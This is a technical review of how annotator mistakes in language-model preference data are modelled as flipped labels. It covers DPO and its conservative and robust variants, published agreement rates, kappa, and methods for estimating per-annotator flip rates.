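# Modelling annotator error as flipped labels in language-model preference training

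## Preference labels, flipped labels and the feedback-consistency parameter

Preference training comes after a language model has learned to predict text. Annotators, who are usually people but can be other language models, read a prompt with two responses and choose the better one. Training then makes responses like the chosen ones more probable. A prompt, its two responses and one annotator's choice make up a comparison, and a preference dataset is a large collection of comparisons.

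Annotators sometimes choose wrongly because they misread prompts, click the wrong button, or get tired and pick without reading. The simplest mathematical description of these errors assumes that every label has the same chance of being reversed, called the flip rate and written ε. Researchers in interactive reinforcement learning, where a person coaches a learning program as it acts, used the same description in 2013 under the name "feedback consistency", and several current methods for language models rely on it. It is convenient because it represents everything that can go wrong with annotators as one number, but that is also the reason to be suspicious of it. If a few people make most of the errors, a single flip rate may weaken the training signal from everyone without reducing those people's influence relative to the others.

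### How comparisons train a model

Most of this work starts from the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for ranking things on the evidence of paired contests. Every response has a score, and the probability that an annotator prefers response A to response B depends only on the difference between their scores:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(score of A − score of B), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The logistic function σ turns a difference of 0 into a probability of 0.5, a difference of 2 into 0.88 and a difference of 6 into 0.998.

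So under this formula, annotators can disagree even if they never make a mistake. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, give one set of assumptions that leads to it. Each response has a fixed true value, each annotator perceives that value shifted by some bias, and the difference between the biases on two responses follows a logistic distribution. The annotator then picks whichever response looks better. When the true values are far apart, the biases rarely reverse their order.

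The older way of using the formula has two stages. The first trains a reward model to score responses by minimising −log σ(score of chosen − score of rejected) over the dataset. The reward model is typically a copy of the language model with an extra layer that outputs a single number. The second stage uses reinforcement learning to tune the language model to produce high-scoring responses. This stage penalises the language model for drifting far from its starting point, because the reward model is accurate only on text that resembles its training data.

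Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed how to do without the separate reward model. They began from the objective of the second stage: maximise the reward minus β times the divergence from a reference model. The reference model is the language model as it stood before preference training, and β sets the strength of the penalty. This problem has an exact solution, in which the probability of a response y to a prompt x is proportional to π₀(y|x) × exp(r(x, y)/β). Here π₀ is the reference model's probability and r is the reward. Turning the equation around gives the reward in terms of the trained model π:

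r(x, y) = β log(π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)) + β log Z(x)

The awkward term is Z(x), a sum over every possible response, which is too expensive to compute. But it depends only on the prompt, so it is the same for both responses in a comparison, and the subtraction inside the Bradley-Terry formula removes it. What remains is a loss on the language model itself, −log σ(m), where the margin m is

m = β [log(π(chosen) / π₀(chosen)) − log(π(rejected) / π₀(rejected))]

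This is direct preference optimization, or DPO. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) credits the change with a simpler implementation and more stable training. The margin is β times the difference between the change in the chosen response's log-probability and the change in the rejected response's, both measured from the reference model. If β = 0.1 and training has raised the chosen response's log-probability by 8 and lowered the rejected response's by 12, the margin is 0.1 × (8 + 12) = 2. Every margin is zero at the start of training, when the model and the reference are identical. A negative margin means that training has shifted the model towards the response the annotator rejected.

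Label errors matter because of how the gradient of this loss weights each comparison. Rafailov and colleagues show that the weight is σ(−m), apart from the constant β. At m = 4, where the model already strongly favours the response the annotator chose, the weight is 0.018. At m = −4 it is 0.982, about 55 times as much. This weighting is sensible when the labels are right, because it concentrates training on the comparisons the model still gets wrong. In their experiments, a version without it could make the language model degenerate. But when the label on an easy comparison is flipped, a good model favours the other response, so the wrong label gets a large weight, which grows as the model improves.

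### What a flip does to the probabilities

Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, write the flip model for language-model preferences. A true preference arises according to the Bradley-Terry model, and then, with probability ε, the dataset records its reverse. If p is the clean Bradley-Terry probability of a label, the probability of finding that label in the dataset is

P(recorded label) = (1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p)

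The first term covers true preferences that were recorded correctly, and the second covers opposite preferences that a flip turned into this label. A margin of 2 gives p = 0.88. With ε = 0.1, the probability of the recorded label is 0.9 × 0.88 + 0.1 × 0.12, or about 0.80. The formula simplifies to ε + (1 − 2ε)p, so flips narrow the range of probabilities from between 0 and 1 to between ε and 1 − ε. Chowdhury and colleagues assume that ε is known and below one half, and suggest tuning it by cross-validation in practice.

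Here, "true preference" means the choice the annotator would have reported without a flip. When two responses have nearly equal scores, that choice can favour the one with the slightly lower score. The model therefore has two sources of randomness, the annotator's choice and the flip, and the gap between the scores distinguishes them.

| Score gap | Clean probability of choosing the better response | Same, with ε = 0.1 | Share of contrary labels that are flips |
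|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 10% |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.69 | 23% |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.80 | 45% |
| 4 | 0.98 | 0.89 | 86% |
| 6 | 0.998 | 0.90 | 98% |

Disagreement over close calls becomes rarer as the gap between two responses grows, but the flip rate stays the same. At a gap of 6, flips account for nearly every label that goes against the better response. At a gap of 2, about 20% of labels go against the better response, although the flip rate is only 10%. Using the share of such labels as the flip rate will therefore overestimate it, often by a lot.

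Close comparisons are common in language data. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues drew all the responses in a comparison from the same model, so the candidates were often alike, and they warn that such questions have no unambiguous right answer. On two of their tasks, the researchers themselves agreed on the best of four texts only about 60% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing, even though they had designed the task and were trying to be consistent.

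In a simulation, the experimenter can control the two kinds of randomness separately. *B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021), a benchmark for reinforcement learning from preferences, uses an artificial teacher that draws a preference from a Bradley-Terry model and then reverses it with probability ε. A separate constant, also called β, sets how sharply the teacher responds to differences in reward. At β = 0 the teacher chooses at random, and as β approaches infinity it always picks the better behaviour. The benchmark tested one teacher with finite β and no flips, and another with infinite β and ε = 0.1. Its two learning algorithms often did badly with either teacher.

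Researchers can't set such parameters in real data, and close calls alone don't reveal whether an annotator's labels were flipped or the annotator was less sensitive to differences in quality. *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues, 2026) compares the flip formula with one that multiplies the score gap by a factor α before applying σ. For small gaps the curves nearly coincide. With ε = 0.1 and α = 0.8, a gap of 1 gives 0.69 under both formulas, but a gap of 6 gives 0.90 under the flip formula and 0.99 under the scaled one. Evidence about a flip rate therefore has to come from comparisons where the answer is obvious, which careful project teams are least inclined to spend money on.

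### Consistency in interactive reinforcement learning

The flip rate has an older counterpart in work on coaching game-playing agents. Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues (2013), in *Policy Shaping*, let a teacher respond "right" or "wrong" to an agent's actions. Earlier methods had mostly converted such remarks into rewards, which meant inventing an exchange rate between praise and points. Griffith and colleagues treated each remark as evidence about whether the action was the best one. They assumed that the teacher knows the right answer and that noise on the way to the agent sometimes garbles it, so that a remark is correct with probability C, the consistency. Their formula for the probability that an action is good is

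C^Δ / (C^Δ + (1 − C)^Δ)

where Δ is the number of "right" labels minus the number of "wrong" ones.

The formula applies Bayes' rule once per label. Before any feedback, the odds that the action is good are even. A "right" label has probability C if the action is good and 1 − C if it is bad, so it multiplies the odds by C/(1 − C), and a "wrong" label divides them by the same amount. After all the labels, the odds are (C/(1 − C))^Δ, where Δ is the number of "right" labels minus the number of "wrong" ones. Each "right" label therefore adds log(C/(1 − C)) to the log-odds, and each "wrong" label subtracts it. This amount is 0.85 at C = 0.7, where one, two and three net "right" labels bring the probability that the action is good to 0.70, 0.84 and 0.93. It is 2.2 at C = 0.9 and zero at C = 0.5. Below 0.5 it is negative, so a "right" label counts as evidence against the action.

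A remark that is right with probability C is a remark reversed with probability 1 − C. Hence C = 1 − ε, and the value of a label is log((1 − ε)/ε). The same arithmetic carries over to comparisons of responses, except that the evidence no longer starts from even odds, because the language model already leans one way. If its margin is a fair estimate of the true score gap, the log-odds that a recorded label matches the true preference are

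m + log((1 − ε)/ε)

With ε = 0.1 and a margin of −4, the log-odds that the label is right are −1.8, which is a 14% chance. In policy shaping, the agent similarly multiplied the probability from the teacher's feedback by the probability from its own experience of the game.

Griffith and colleagues also tested the algorithm with wrong values of C. In small versions of Pac-Man and Frogger, they simulated a teacher whose true consistency was 0.8 and who commented on half of the actions. With C set to 0.55, the agent learned about as slowly as an agent with no teacher, because a lower C in the formula reduces the weight of every label, including the four in five that were correct. With C set to 1.0, the agent learned faster than with the correct value, although they warn that overestimating C can lead to a worse policy, especially where feedback is rare.

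Griffith and colleagues doubted that one fixed C would suit real people and proposed estimating the value during learning. Cederborg, Grover and colleagues (2015), in *Policy Shaping With Human Teachers*, tried the method with 26 volunteers. They defined C as the probability that a given teacher's evaluation is correct, but set it to 0.7 for all 26, so each label had the same influence whether the volunteer was careful or careless. Even so, the agent averaged 462 points on one board and 413 on another with the volunteers' feedback, compared with 426 and 354 without a teacher.

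A simulated teacher in the same experiment did worse than the people, with 444 and 372 points. It had learned one winning strategy and marked other moves as bad even when they also led to a win. Feedback consistency is always measured against some set of answers treated as correct, and using this teacher's answers would have counted good human judgements as errors.

Counting labels has another weakness, which Cederborg and colleagues concede in a footnote. A person who misjudges a situation once will probably misjudge it again, so five labels from one teacher provide less evidence than the formula implies. Language models present a more basic difficulty because, as Sun and colleagues point out, each response in typical datasets appears in only one comparison. With no repeated labels to count, any judgement about whether a label is wrong must rely on what a model has learned from other comparisons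 or on who supplied the label.

### The 10% random answer

The assumption reached deep learning through Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*. They trained agents for Atari games and simulated robots by showing contractors pairs of video clips, each one or two seconds long, and fitting a reward model to their choices with the Bradley-Terry formula. They adjusted the formula to assume a 10% chance that the person answers uniformly at random, reasoning that people have a constant probability of error even when one clip is far better than the other.

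A random answer is still right half the time, so a 10% chance of a random answer is equivalent to a flip rate of 5%. The random-answer model gives 0.9p + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.9p + 0.05, and the flip formula ε + (1 − 2ε)p gives the same expression at ε = 0.05. Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) stated the assumption as a 10% chance of a random answer in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*. Readers who use that 10% as a flip rate in another method will double the intended correction.

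During training, the adjustment keeps every predicted probability at or above 0.05. Under the plain loss, a label that contradicts the reward model by a gap of 10 adds about 10 to the loss, and the amount keeps rising with the gap. With the adjustment, no single label can add more than −log 0.05, or about 3. This limits how much one misclick on an obvious pair can affect the reward model.

There is little evidence for the particular value. Christiano and colleagues list the adjustment among changes that early experiments had found helpful, but their reported ablations, which remove parts of the method one at a time, do not remove this one. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, observe that the 2017 paper does not explain how the number was chosen, and fit the constant to data instead. Ibarz and colleagues found error rates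 of 5% to 10% in their human-labelled runs, so a flip rate of 5% was at the low end. When they injected errors at such rates into simulated labels, performance fell little in most games but badly in Montezuma's Revenge, where rewards are scarce. Their reward model already included the 5% allowance, so the experiment shows the harm that remained with it but not how much the allowance helped.

Whether a label counts as a mistake also depends on the preference model. Knox and colleagues describe two clips of a speeding car. In one, the car is about to hit a brick wall but has not yet lost any points, and in the other, it loses some points for a scrape but escapes a crash. A model that adds up the points within each clip predicts that people will prefer the first. Knox and colleagues suspect, plausibly, that most people prefer the second. Fitting a flip rate on top of the wrong preference model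 would count such choices as annotator error.

The standard method for training language models on preferences then dropped this allowance. Ziegler and colleagues, several of whom had worked on the 2017 paper, fitted their reward model with the ordinary loss and no random-answer term. The DPO loss has no such term either. Flip rates later returned as an optional correction, for instance in conservative DPO and robust DPO, two variants of the DPO loss that take the flip rate ε as a setting.

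### One rate, or a rate for each annotator

Christiano and colleagues used one error rate for all contractors, although their results suggested that this may have been too coarse. On most of their Atari games, human feedback did about as well as simulated feedback or slightly worse, and it often only matched simulated feedback that had 40% fewer labels. They name inconsistency between contractors who labelled the same run as one possible reason.

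Methods for language models now correct for annotator error at the level of the dataset, the comparison or the annotator. Conservative and robust DPO use one rate for the whole dataset. *GRAM* (2025), a reward model for use across many tasks, also applies a single smoothing rate to all its fine-tuning data, with the stated aim of better generalisation. Other methods weight each comparison by how plausible its label looks. A third group estimates a reliability η for each annotator, which is the probability that the annotator records the true preference. Hosseini and colleagues write this as the flip formula with a separate probability for every annotator, so the dataset must record who gave each label.

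Suppose two annotators each label half of a dataset, one with a flip rate of 2% and the other with a flip rate of 30%. The overall flip rate is 16%, and a correction at that rate gives every label a weight of log(0.84/0.16), or 1.66. Using each annotator's own flip rate instead, the careful annotator's labels get a weight of 3.89 and the careless annotator's get 0.85. Although the overall rate is correct as an average, it gives the careful annotator's labels less than half the weight they should have and the careless annotator's labels about twice as much as they should have.

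Suppose both annotators contradict the model with a margin of −3. Using the overall rate, each label has a 21% chance of being right, and a method that weights comparisons by that probability will discount the two equally. Using each annotator's own rate, the careful annotator's label has a 71% chance of being right, so the model can learn from it, while the careless annotator's label has a 10% chance.

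## Measuring annotator agreement and turning it into a flip rate

All of these corrections need a flip rate, which can't be calculated directly from a dataset with one label per comparison. The usual starting point is to have several people label some of the same comparisons and count how often they choose the same response. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) kept the cost down by usually collecting one label per comparison and drawing only 10% to 20% of each annotator's questions from a pool that other annotators also labelled.

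The agreement rate alone doesn't distinguish errors from close calls, or from cases where people want different things from a response.

### Published agreement rates

Stiennon and colleagues asked hired annotators which of two summaries of a Reddit post was better. The annotators agreed with each other on 72% of the shared comparisons in the training data. The researchers, who had written the instructions, did no better among themselves. On pairs of summaries from one of their models, two researchers agreed 73% of the time (±4 points), while an annotator and a researcher agreed 77% (±2 points).

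Agreement depended more on how difficult the comparison was. The researchers agreed with each other about 65% of the time when both summaries were varied samples from the same model, and about 80% of the time when one summary was written by a model and the other by a person.

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, found similar agreement rates for responses to written instructions. The annotators who produced their training data agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. A separate group from the same vendors agreed 77.3% of the time, although only the first group had passed a screening test. Screened annotators can therefore still disagree a lot, but this isn't evidence against screening, because the two groups may not have judged equally hard material.

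Newer datasets show no clear improvement. *RMB* (2024), a benchmark for reward models, reports 70% agreement among student annotators on which response was more helpful and 86% on which was less harmful. *HREF* (2024), a test of how well models follow instructions, collected four labels per comparison and found average agreement of 67.0%, ranging from 59.5% to 74.3% across its 11 task categories.

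*TaP* (Jin, Shen and colleagues, 2025) reports the highest of the recent agreement figures for helpfulness. Three PhD students labelled 300 pairs of Chinese responses, and any two of them agreed 77% to 80% of the time. The paper describes 60% to 75% as usual in earlier work. But many of the pairs were probably easy to judge, because the two responses in each pair came from different models, out of a pool of 65 in which the largest had several hundred times as many parameters as the smallest.

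### Correcting for chance

Agreement rates are hard to compare when annotators have different numbers of options, because the rate expected by chance changes. Ziegler and colleagues agreed with their hired annotators on the best of four options 38% of the time on one task and 46% on another. Random guessing would give 25%, so these rates are better than they look.

The measured agreement rate also depends on how ties are counted. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, had 58 people, mostly graduate students, compare chatbot answers and allowed them to declare a tie. On the first question of each conversation, the annotators agreed 63% of the time if ties counted as a third option, and 81% if ties were excluded.

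Cohen's kappa, written κ, puts such figures on a common scale:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 0 when people agree no more often than chance would predict and 1 when they always agree. Ziegler and colleagues' agreement with their annotators gives a kappa of 0.17 on the first task and 0.28 on the second. Ziegler and colleagues agreed with each other about 60% of the time, which gives 0.47. The other group of researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time when choosing between two options, which gives 0.46, so the two groups were about equally consistent.

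Kappa corrects for chance agreement but not for how hard the comparisons are, so it doesn't remove every difference between studies. In Zheng and colleagues' study, kappa is 0.45 with ties and 0.62 without them. Leaving out ties removed about a third of the votes, and the remaining comparisons were easier because the removed votes were those where at least one person had found the answers hard to separate.

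Datasets that record the strength of a preference need quadratic-weighted kappa, which weights each disagreement by the square of the distance between the two labels. "Slightly better" against "slightly worse" therefore counts for much less than "much better" against "much worse". In *HelpSteer2* (2024), about 1,000 annotators rated responses from 0 to 4. The weighted kappa for helpfulness was initially 0.465, and was 0.706 after the vendor had put every annotation through at least two human reviews.

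Later papers report much higher values, but they calculated them after filtering out disagreement. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) collected three to five labels for most comparisons on a scale from −3 to 3, with no option for a tie. The weighted kappa of these labels was 0.489. Keeping the three most similar labels for each comparison, and dropping the comparison if those three still spanned more than two points, raised kappa to 0.843. Dropping comparisons whose average rounded to zero raised it again, to 0.878. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) kept the comparisons that averaged zero but otherwise filtered in the same way, and reports 0.890 for 40,476 comparisons labelled by more than 6,400 annotators.

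Keeping only the labels that agree raises measured agreement, whatever the quality of the labels. Suppose five people choose among the six options at random. At least three of their labels must fall on the same side of zero, and three labels on the same side never span more than two points, so this filter would not drop a single comparison. The weighted kappa of the surviving labels would be above 0.8. The real annotators were far from random, since their unfiltered kappa was 0.489 and that of random labels is about zero. The unfiltered kappa is the informative figure for estimating annotator error.

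### From agreement to a flip rate

The conversion is simple if every comparison has a clear right answer. Suppose two annotators each make errors with probability ε, independently of one another. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so the agreement rate A is

A = (1 − ε)² + ε²

Solving for the flip rate gives

ε = (1 − √(2A − 1)) / 2

An agreement rate of 73% corresponds to a flip rate of about 16%, and a rate of 63% to about 24.5%. The flip rate is well below the disagreement rate because a mistake by either annotator alone causes a disagreement. Using the 27% disagreement rate in the first case as the flip rate would overestimate it by about two thirds.

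Real datasets contain close calls, and these have to go into the formula too. Let p be the probability that an annotator who makes no errors prefers the first response. With flips, the probability of a label for the first response is q = ε + (1 − 2ε)p, as in the mixture formula. Two annotators agree with probability q² + (1 − q)², which equals 1/2 + (2q − 1)²/2. And since 2q − 1 = (1 − 2ε)(2p − 1), averaging over all the comparisons gives

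A = 1/2 + (1 − 2ε)² E[(2p − 1)²] / 2

where E means the average over comparisons. The quantity (2p − 1)² measures how clear-cut a comparison is. It is 1 if careful annotators would all choose the same response and 0 if they would split evenly.

The agreement rate therefore determines only the product of two unknowns, one for errors and one for how clear-cut the comparisons are. At 73% the product is 0.46, and very different datasets can produce it:

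- Every comparison is clear-cut, and annotators flip 16% of labels.
- Annotators flip 10% of labels, and without flips every comparison would split 92 to 8.
- Nobody makes errors, and every comparison splits 84 to 16.
- Nobody makes errors, 46% of comparisons are obvious, and the other 54% are toss-ups.

Labelling more comparisons twice would measure the product more precisely but would not separate its factors. Kappa doesn't help either, because with two options that annotators choose equally often, κ = 2A − 1, which is the same product.

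The table applies both extreme readings to the published rates for two-way choices.

| Source | Annotators and task | Agreement | Flip rate if every comparison is clear-cut | Split if nobody makes errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stiennon and colleagues | Hired annotators, summaries | 72% | 17% | 83 to 17 |
| Ouyang and colleagues | Screened annotators, instructions | 72.6% | 16% | 84 to 16 |
| Ouyang and colleagues | Unscreened annotators, instructions | 77.3% | 13% | 87 to 13 |
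| *RMB* | Students, helpfulness | 70% | 18% | 82 to 18 |
| *RMB* | Students, harmlessness | 86% | 8% | 92 to 8 |
| Zheng and colleagues | Mostly graduate students, ties left out | 81% | 11% | 89 to 11 |

If errors are independent, the flip rates in the table are upper limits, because accounting for close calls can only lower them. The two rows for *RMB* suggest that these limits are often far too high. The flip rate is more than twice as high for helpfulness, probably because helpfulness questions have more close calls and leave more room for different standards. Students are unlikely to misread or misclick that much more often on those questions.

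A third label on each comparison adds some information. Stiennon and colleagues found that a majority vote of three annotators agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, up from 72% for a single annotator. If the disagreements had come only from a mixture of obvious comparisons and toss-ups, voting would not have helped, because three guesses about a toss-up are no better than one. If every label had the same 17% chance of going against the better response, voting would have raised agreement to about 78%, close to the observed 77%. But that 17% could consist of errors, genuine differences of opinion, or both, and these begin to be distinguishable only with many labels per comparison. The flip rate ε could then be estimated from the most one-sided comparisons, because the minority share can't fall below ε even when the answer is obvious.

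Independence is the weakest assumption in the calculation. If two annotators both favour longer responses regardless of content, they will agree on many wrong answers, and the true error rate can exceed the supposed upper limit. This is a particular concern when the annotators are language models. Jin and colleagues found that six models agreed with one another on 90% to 96% of pairs, but agreed with the three students on only 74% to 90%. The models' higher agreement with one another could mean that they made fewer careless errors than the students or that they shared biases.

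The formula also assumes that both annotators have the same flip rate. In the earlier example, a careful annotator flips 2% of labels and a careless one flips 30%. They agree on 69% of clear-cut comparisons, so the formula gives each of them a flip rate of 19%. One pair's agreement rate doesn't show whose labels to discount. Low agreement is also an imperfect guide to whose labels are useless. When Stiennon and colleagues left out annotators with poorer agreement rates, their reward model did not become more accurate.

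### The claim that 20% to 40% of labels are noise

Papers on robust preference training often state that 20% to 40% of preference labels are wrong. The figure appears to come from *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models* (Gao, Alon and Metzler, 2024), which includes a table of noise rates compiled from earlier work. Only one of the table's ten entries is about human annotators. It gives a range of 19% to 37%, which Gao and colleagues take from Zheng and colleagues and describe as the noise in crowdworkers' preferences.

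The ends of that range, 19% and 37%, come from subtracting Zheng and colleagues' agreement rates, 81% and 63%, from 100%. They are therefore rates of disagreement between two people, most of them graduate students. The 37% includes cases where one person picked a winner and the other declared a tie, which few people would call a wrong label. If annotators' errors are independent, the conversion shows that a 19% disagreement rate implies a flip rate of at most 11%.

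The other nine entries cover language models acting as judges and reward models, with rates from 15% to about 41%. The entry for AI judges on the same chatbot answers, 15% to 34%, again matches 100% minus Zheng and colleagues' agreement rates, this time between GPT-4 and people. These rates help in deciding whether to trust a model's labels, but they are poor estimates of error in human labels. When a person and a model disagree, either may be wrong, or the two answers may be close in quality. Zheng and colleagues also found that agreement between GPT-4 and people rose from 70% to nearly 100% as the quality gap between the two chatbots widened. A constant flip rate would have kept agreement below 100% however wide the gap.

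Liang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *ROPO*, repeat the claim for both human and language-model annotators and attribute it to "many recent studies". The seven works they cite are Gao and colleagues' paper and the six sources of its table, so the citations add no support beyond what Gao and colleagues had already compiled. Liang and colleagues also use a noise level of 20% to 30%, again from Gao and colleagues, to explain why discarding 20% or 30% of the data worked well in their experiments.

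The size of the flip rate matters in practice. Gao and colleagues trained a language model with DPO on labels with controlled amounts of noise and measured how often its responses beat those of the model before preference training. Below 30% noise, adding 10 percentage points of noise lowered this win rate by less than 10 points. Above 40%, the same increase lowered it by 20 to 30 points. A team that believes 40% of its labels are flipped would reasonably accept drastic corrections that make little sense at 10%.

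Their definition of noise also covers more than flips. They count a label as noisy if it contradicts the ranking of a reward model they treat as correct, so an annotator who picks the slightly worse of two nearly equal responses adds to the noise rate. One of their three simulated annotators makes only this kind of error, drawing its choices from the Bradley-Terry formula. At the same noise rate, it did about as much harm as an annotator that flipped labels at random. This is a reason to care about contrary labels whatever their cause, but their share is not an estimate of ε.

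### Annotators who contradict themselves

Asking the same annotator the same question twice measures error more directly than comparing different annotators, because differences in taste between people, such as a liking for short answers, can't cause the disagreement. If the annotator's true preference is stable and the two labels have independent errors, each with flip rate ε, the labels contradict each other with probability 2ε(1 − ε), which is 18% when ε is 10%.

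Close calls still inflate this estimate, because someone who finds two responses equally good may choose differently each time without making a mistake. The estimate can also be too low, since people may repeat a mistake by misjudging the question again or remembering their first answer, and then no contradiction shows up.

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, looked for contradictions in PRISM, where people rated chatbot responses from 0 to 100, and PluriHarms, where they rated, on the same scale, how harmful prompts were. They paired similar prompts that the same person had rated and called a pair inconsistent if the scores differed by at least 15 points. In PluriHarms, 240 of 673 pairs (36%) were inconsistent. For PRISM, they report 136 of 683 pairs (20%) in one table and 24,138 of 43,933 (55%) in another, both at the same similarity threshold.

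Even without that discrepancy, these percentages would not be flip rates. Two similar prompts can deserve different scores, and so can two different responses to one prompt. Of the 136 inconsistent pairs in PRISM, only 65 involved the same response, and only 44 involved the same response from the same model. A rating can also change by 15 points without reversing a choice between two responses.

The 44 exact repeats are much better evidence that people contradict themselves. One person scored the same reply to "Hello" 10, then 50, then 100. But the 44 includes only contradictions, so calculating an error rate would also require the number of exact repeats that people scored consistently.

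Ghafouri and colleagues sorted the 44 cases by likely cause, which required considerable judgement. They attributed 25 to people having no real preference about the content, as with the greeting, 14 to preferences people made up on the spot from whatever seemed important, and one to an unsettled opinion. Only four looked like misreading or confusion about the task, the kind of mistake a flip rate is meant to represent. A person with no preference has no true label to reverse, so the flip model fits most of these cases badly.

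Wording also had a large effect. PluriHarms contains three pairs of prompts that the researchers judged to be asking for the same thing in different words. In 16.7% of cases, the same person's ratings of the two prompts in a pair differed by more than 30 points. The share was 5% for two questions about the education of Goldman Sachs executives and 24% for two requests to sabotage a nuclear reactor. One person scored the first reactor prompt 100 for harm and the second 0.

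Inconsistency also varied smoothly across annotators, with no separate group of bad ones, and demographic and psychological traits hardly predicted it. If comparisons behave like these ratings, a single average flip rate would misjudge most individuals less severely than in the example of the 2% and 30% annotators. However, the less consistent half of PluriHarms annotators gave harm ratings about 13 points lower on average than the others, and a model of random flips doesn't capture this systematic difference.

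### Known answers, repeated questions and tuning

A more direct way to estimate the flip rate ε is to include comparisons with obvious answers and use the share of wrong labels as the estimate.

The test needs enough questions to estimate an annotator's flip rate precisely. *HREF* admitted annotators who labelled at least 9 of 10 easy comparisons correctly, but an annotator with a flip rate of 20% would pass that test 38% of the time. The annotators who passed still agreed on only 67% of the real comparisons. Errors alone would explain that only if the flip rate were above 20%. The disagreement more likely came from comparisons where the responses were close in quality, but ten questions are too few to be sure. Even with 100 questions, an annotator who gets 10 wrong could plausibly have a flip rate anywhere from 6% to 17%.

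The choice of questions can bias the result. Obvious comparisons may also be easier to read, in which case they understate the errors people make on long technical responses. *RMB* checked its AI judges on comparisons where everyone agreed. Testing annotators on such comparisons would miss errors, because a comparison on which one person slipped is not unanimous and is left out.

When the right answer is unknown, discussion can partly substitute for it. Stiennon and colleagues agreed with each other about 95% of the time on comparisons they had discussed. Zheng and colleagues showed people GPT-4's judgements that differed from their own. The people called these judgements reasonable in 75% of cases and were willing to change their own choice in 34%. Some of these changes must have corrected oversights, but people also give way to confident arguments, so the share of changed answers is at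 best a rough guide to the share of errors.

Repeated questions cost little to add. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating 5% to 8% of each annotator's items, with at least 20 other items before each repeat and preferably in another session. In their example, five annotators label 2,000 items each at $0.50 per label, so repeating 5% adds 500 labels and $250 to a $5,000 budget. If those 500 repeats produced 90 contradictions, the formula would give an average flip rate of between about 8% and 12%, provided the comparisons were clear-cut.

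Estimates for individuals are much less precise. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest at least 15 to 20 repeats per annotator, but four contradictions in 20 repeats are compatible with a flip rate from 4% to 30%. Twenty repeats are enough to catch someone who clicks at random, and would therefore contradict themselves half the time, but too few to set a different weight for each of the remaining annotators. Repeating mainly obvious comparisons would partly solve the problem of close calls, but annotators would remember their earlier answers more easily.

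The remaining option is to choose ε by results instead of measuring it. Liang and colleagues tried several values for conservative and robust DPO on each dataset and kept the best, noting that the true proportion of noise is unknown in practice. This approach is appealing because it needs no extra labels. But a setting that softens the training signal can improve a model for reasons unrelated to flipped labels, such as reducing overfitting. The value that works best for a given model and dataset may therefore be far from the rate at which annotators make mistakes.

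## Correcting the loss with one flip rate for the whole dataset

A team that has estimated the flip rate can build it into the training loss. The mixture likelihood, conservative DPO (cDPO) and robust DPO (rDPO) do this in different ways, but all three use a single ε and ignore who gave each label. This makes them easy to apply to almost any preference dataset, but they can reduce a careless annotator's influence only indirectly, when that person's labels contradict what the model has learned from everyone's labels.

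### Three losses from the same flip model

The ordinary DPO loss on a comparison is L(m) = −log σ(m), where m is the margin. Reversing a label swaps the chosen and rejected responses, so the margin changes from m to −m. The effect on the loss is simple:

L(−m) = L(m) + m

If the model favours the chosen response with a margin of 3, reversing the label raises the loss by 3, from 0.05 to 3.05.

The mixture likelihood uses the flip formula directly. The probability of the recorded label is (1 − ε)σ(m) + εσ(−m), and the loss is its negative logarithm:

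−log[(1 − ε)σ(m) + εσ(−m)]

Christiano and colleagues trained their 2017 reward model with this loss, using ε = 0.05. At ε = 0.1, a single label can contribute at most −log ε ≈ 2.3 to the loss.

cDPO moves the logarithm inside the average:

(1 − ε)L(m) + εL(−m) = L(m) + εm

By Jensen's inequality, the logarithm of an average is at least as large as the average of the logarithms. The cDPO loss is therefore never smaller than the mixture loss, and the two are equal only at a margin of 0. Because cDPO averages the logarithms, it lacks the mixture loss's limit on how much one bad label can contribute. At ε = 0.1 and a margin of −6, the mixture loss is 2.3, while the cDPO loss is 5.4, not much below DPO's 6.0.

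Chowdhury and colleagues derive cDPO in this way and credit it to a 2023 note by Eric Mitchell, one of the inventors of DPO. The formula is the same as in label smoothing, an older technique that discourages overconfidence in classifiers by training them to give the recorded answer a probability such as 0.9 instead of 1.

rDPO changes a sign and divides by 1 − 2ε:

[(1 − ε)L(m) − εL(−m)] / (1 − 2ε) = L(m) − εm / (1 − 2ε)

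So cDPO adds a multiple of the margin to the DPO loss, and rDPO subtracts one. Chowdhury and colleagues designed rDPO to be unbiased, meaning that its average over random flips equals the DPO loss on the true preference. The proof takes a few lines. Let m be the margin in favour of the truly preferred response. With probability 1 − ε the label is correct and the margin is m, and with probability ε the label is reversed and the margin is −m. The DPO part of the loss then averages

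(1 − ε)L(m) + εL(−m) = L(m) + εm

The average margin is (1 − ε)m − εm = (1 − 2ε)m, so the subtracted part averages εm. The two εm terms cancel, leaving L(m).

The displayed line in this proof is also the cDPO loss. Training plain DPO on randomly flipped labels is therefore the same, on average, as training cDPO on clean labels. The flips already smooth the labels, so training cDPO on the flipped labels smooths them a second time.

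The choice of loss affects the margins a model would learn from unlimited data. Suppose two responses have a true score gap of 4 and ε is 0.1. DPO would learn a margin of 2.0 and cDPO a margin of 1.4, while rDPO and the mixture likelihood would both recover the true gap of 4. All four losses put the responses in the right order, but cDPO's margin is further from the true gap than that of DPO, which makes no correction. The argument for cDPO therefore has to be about limited data, where smaller margins may reduce overfitting.

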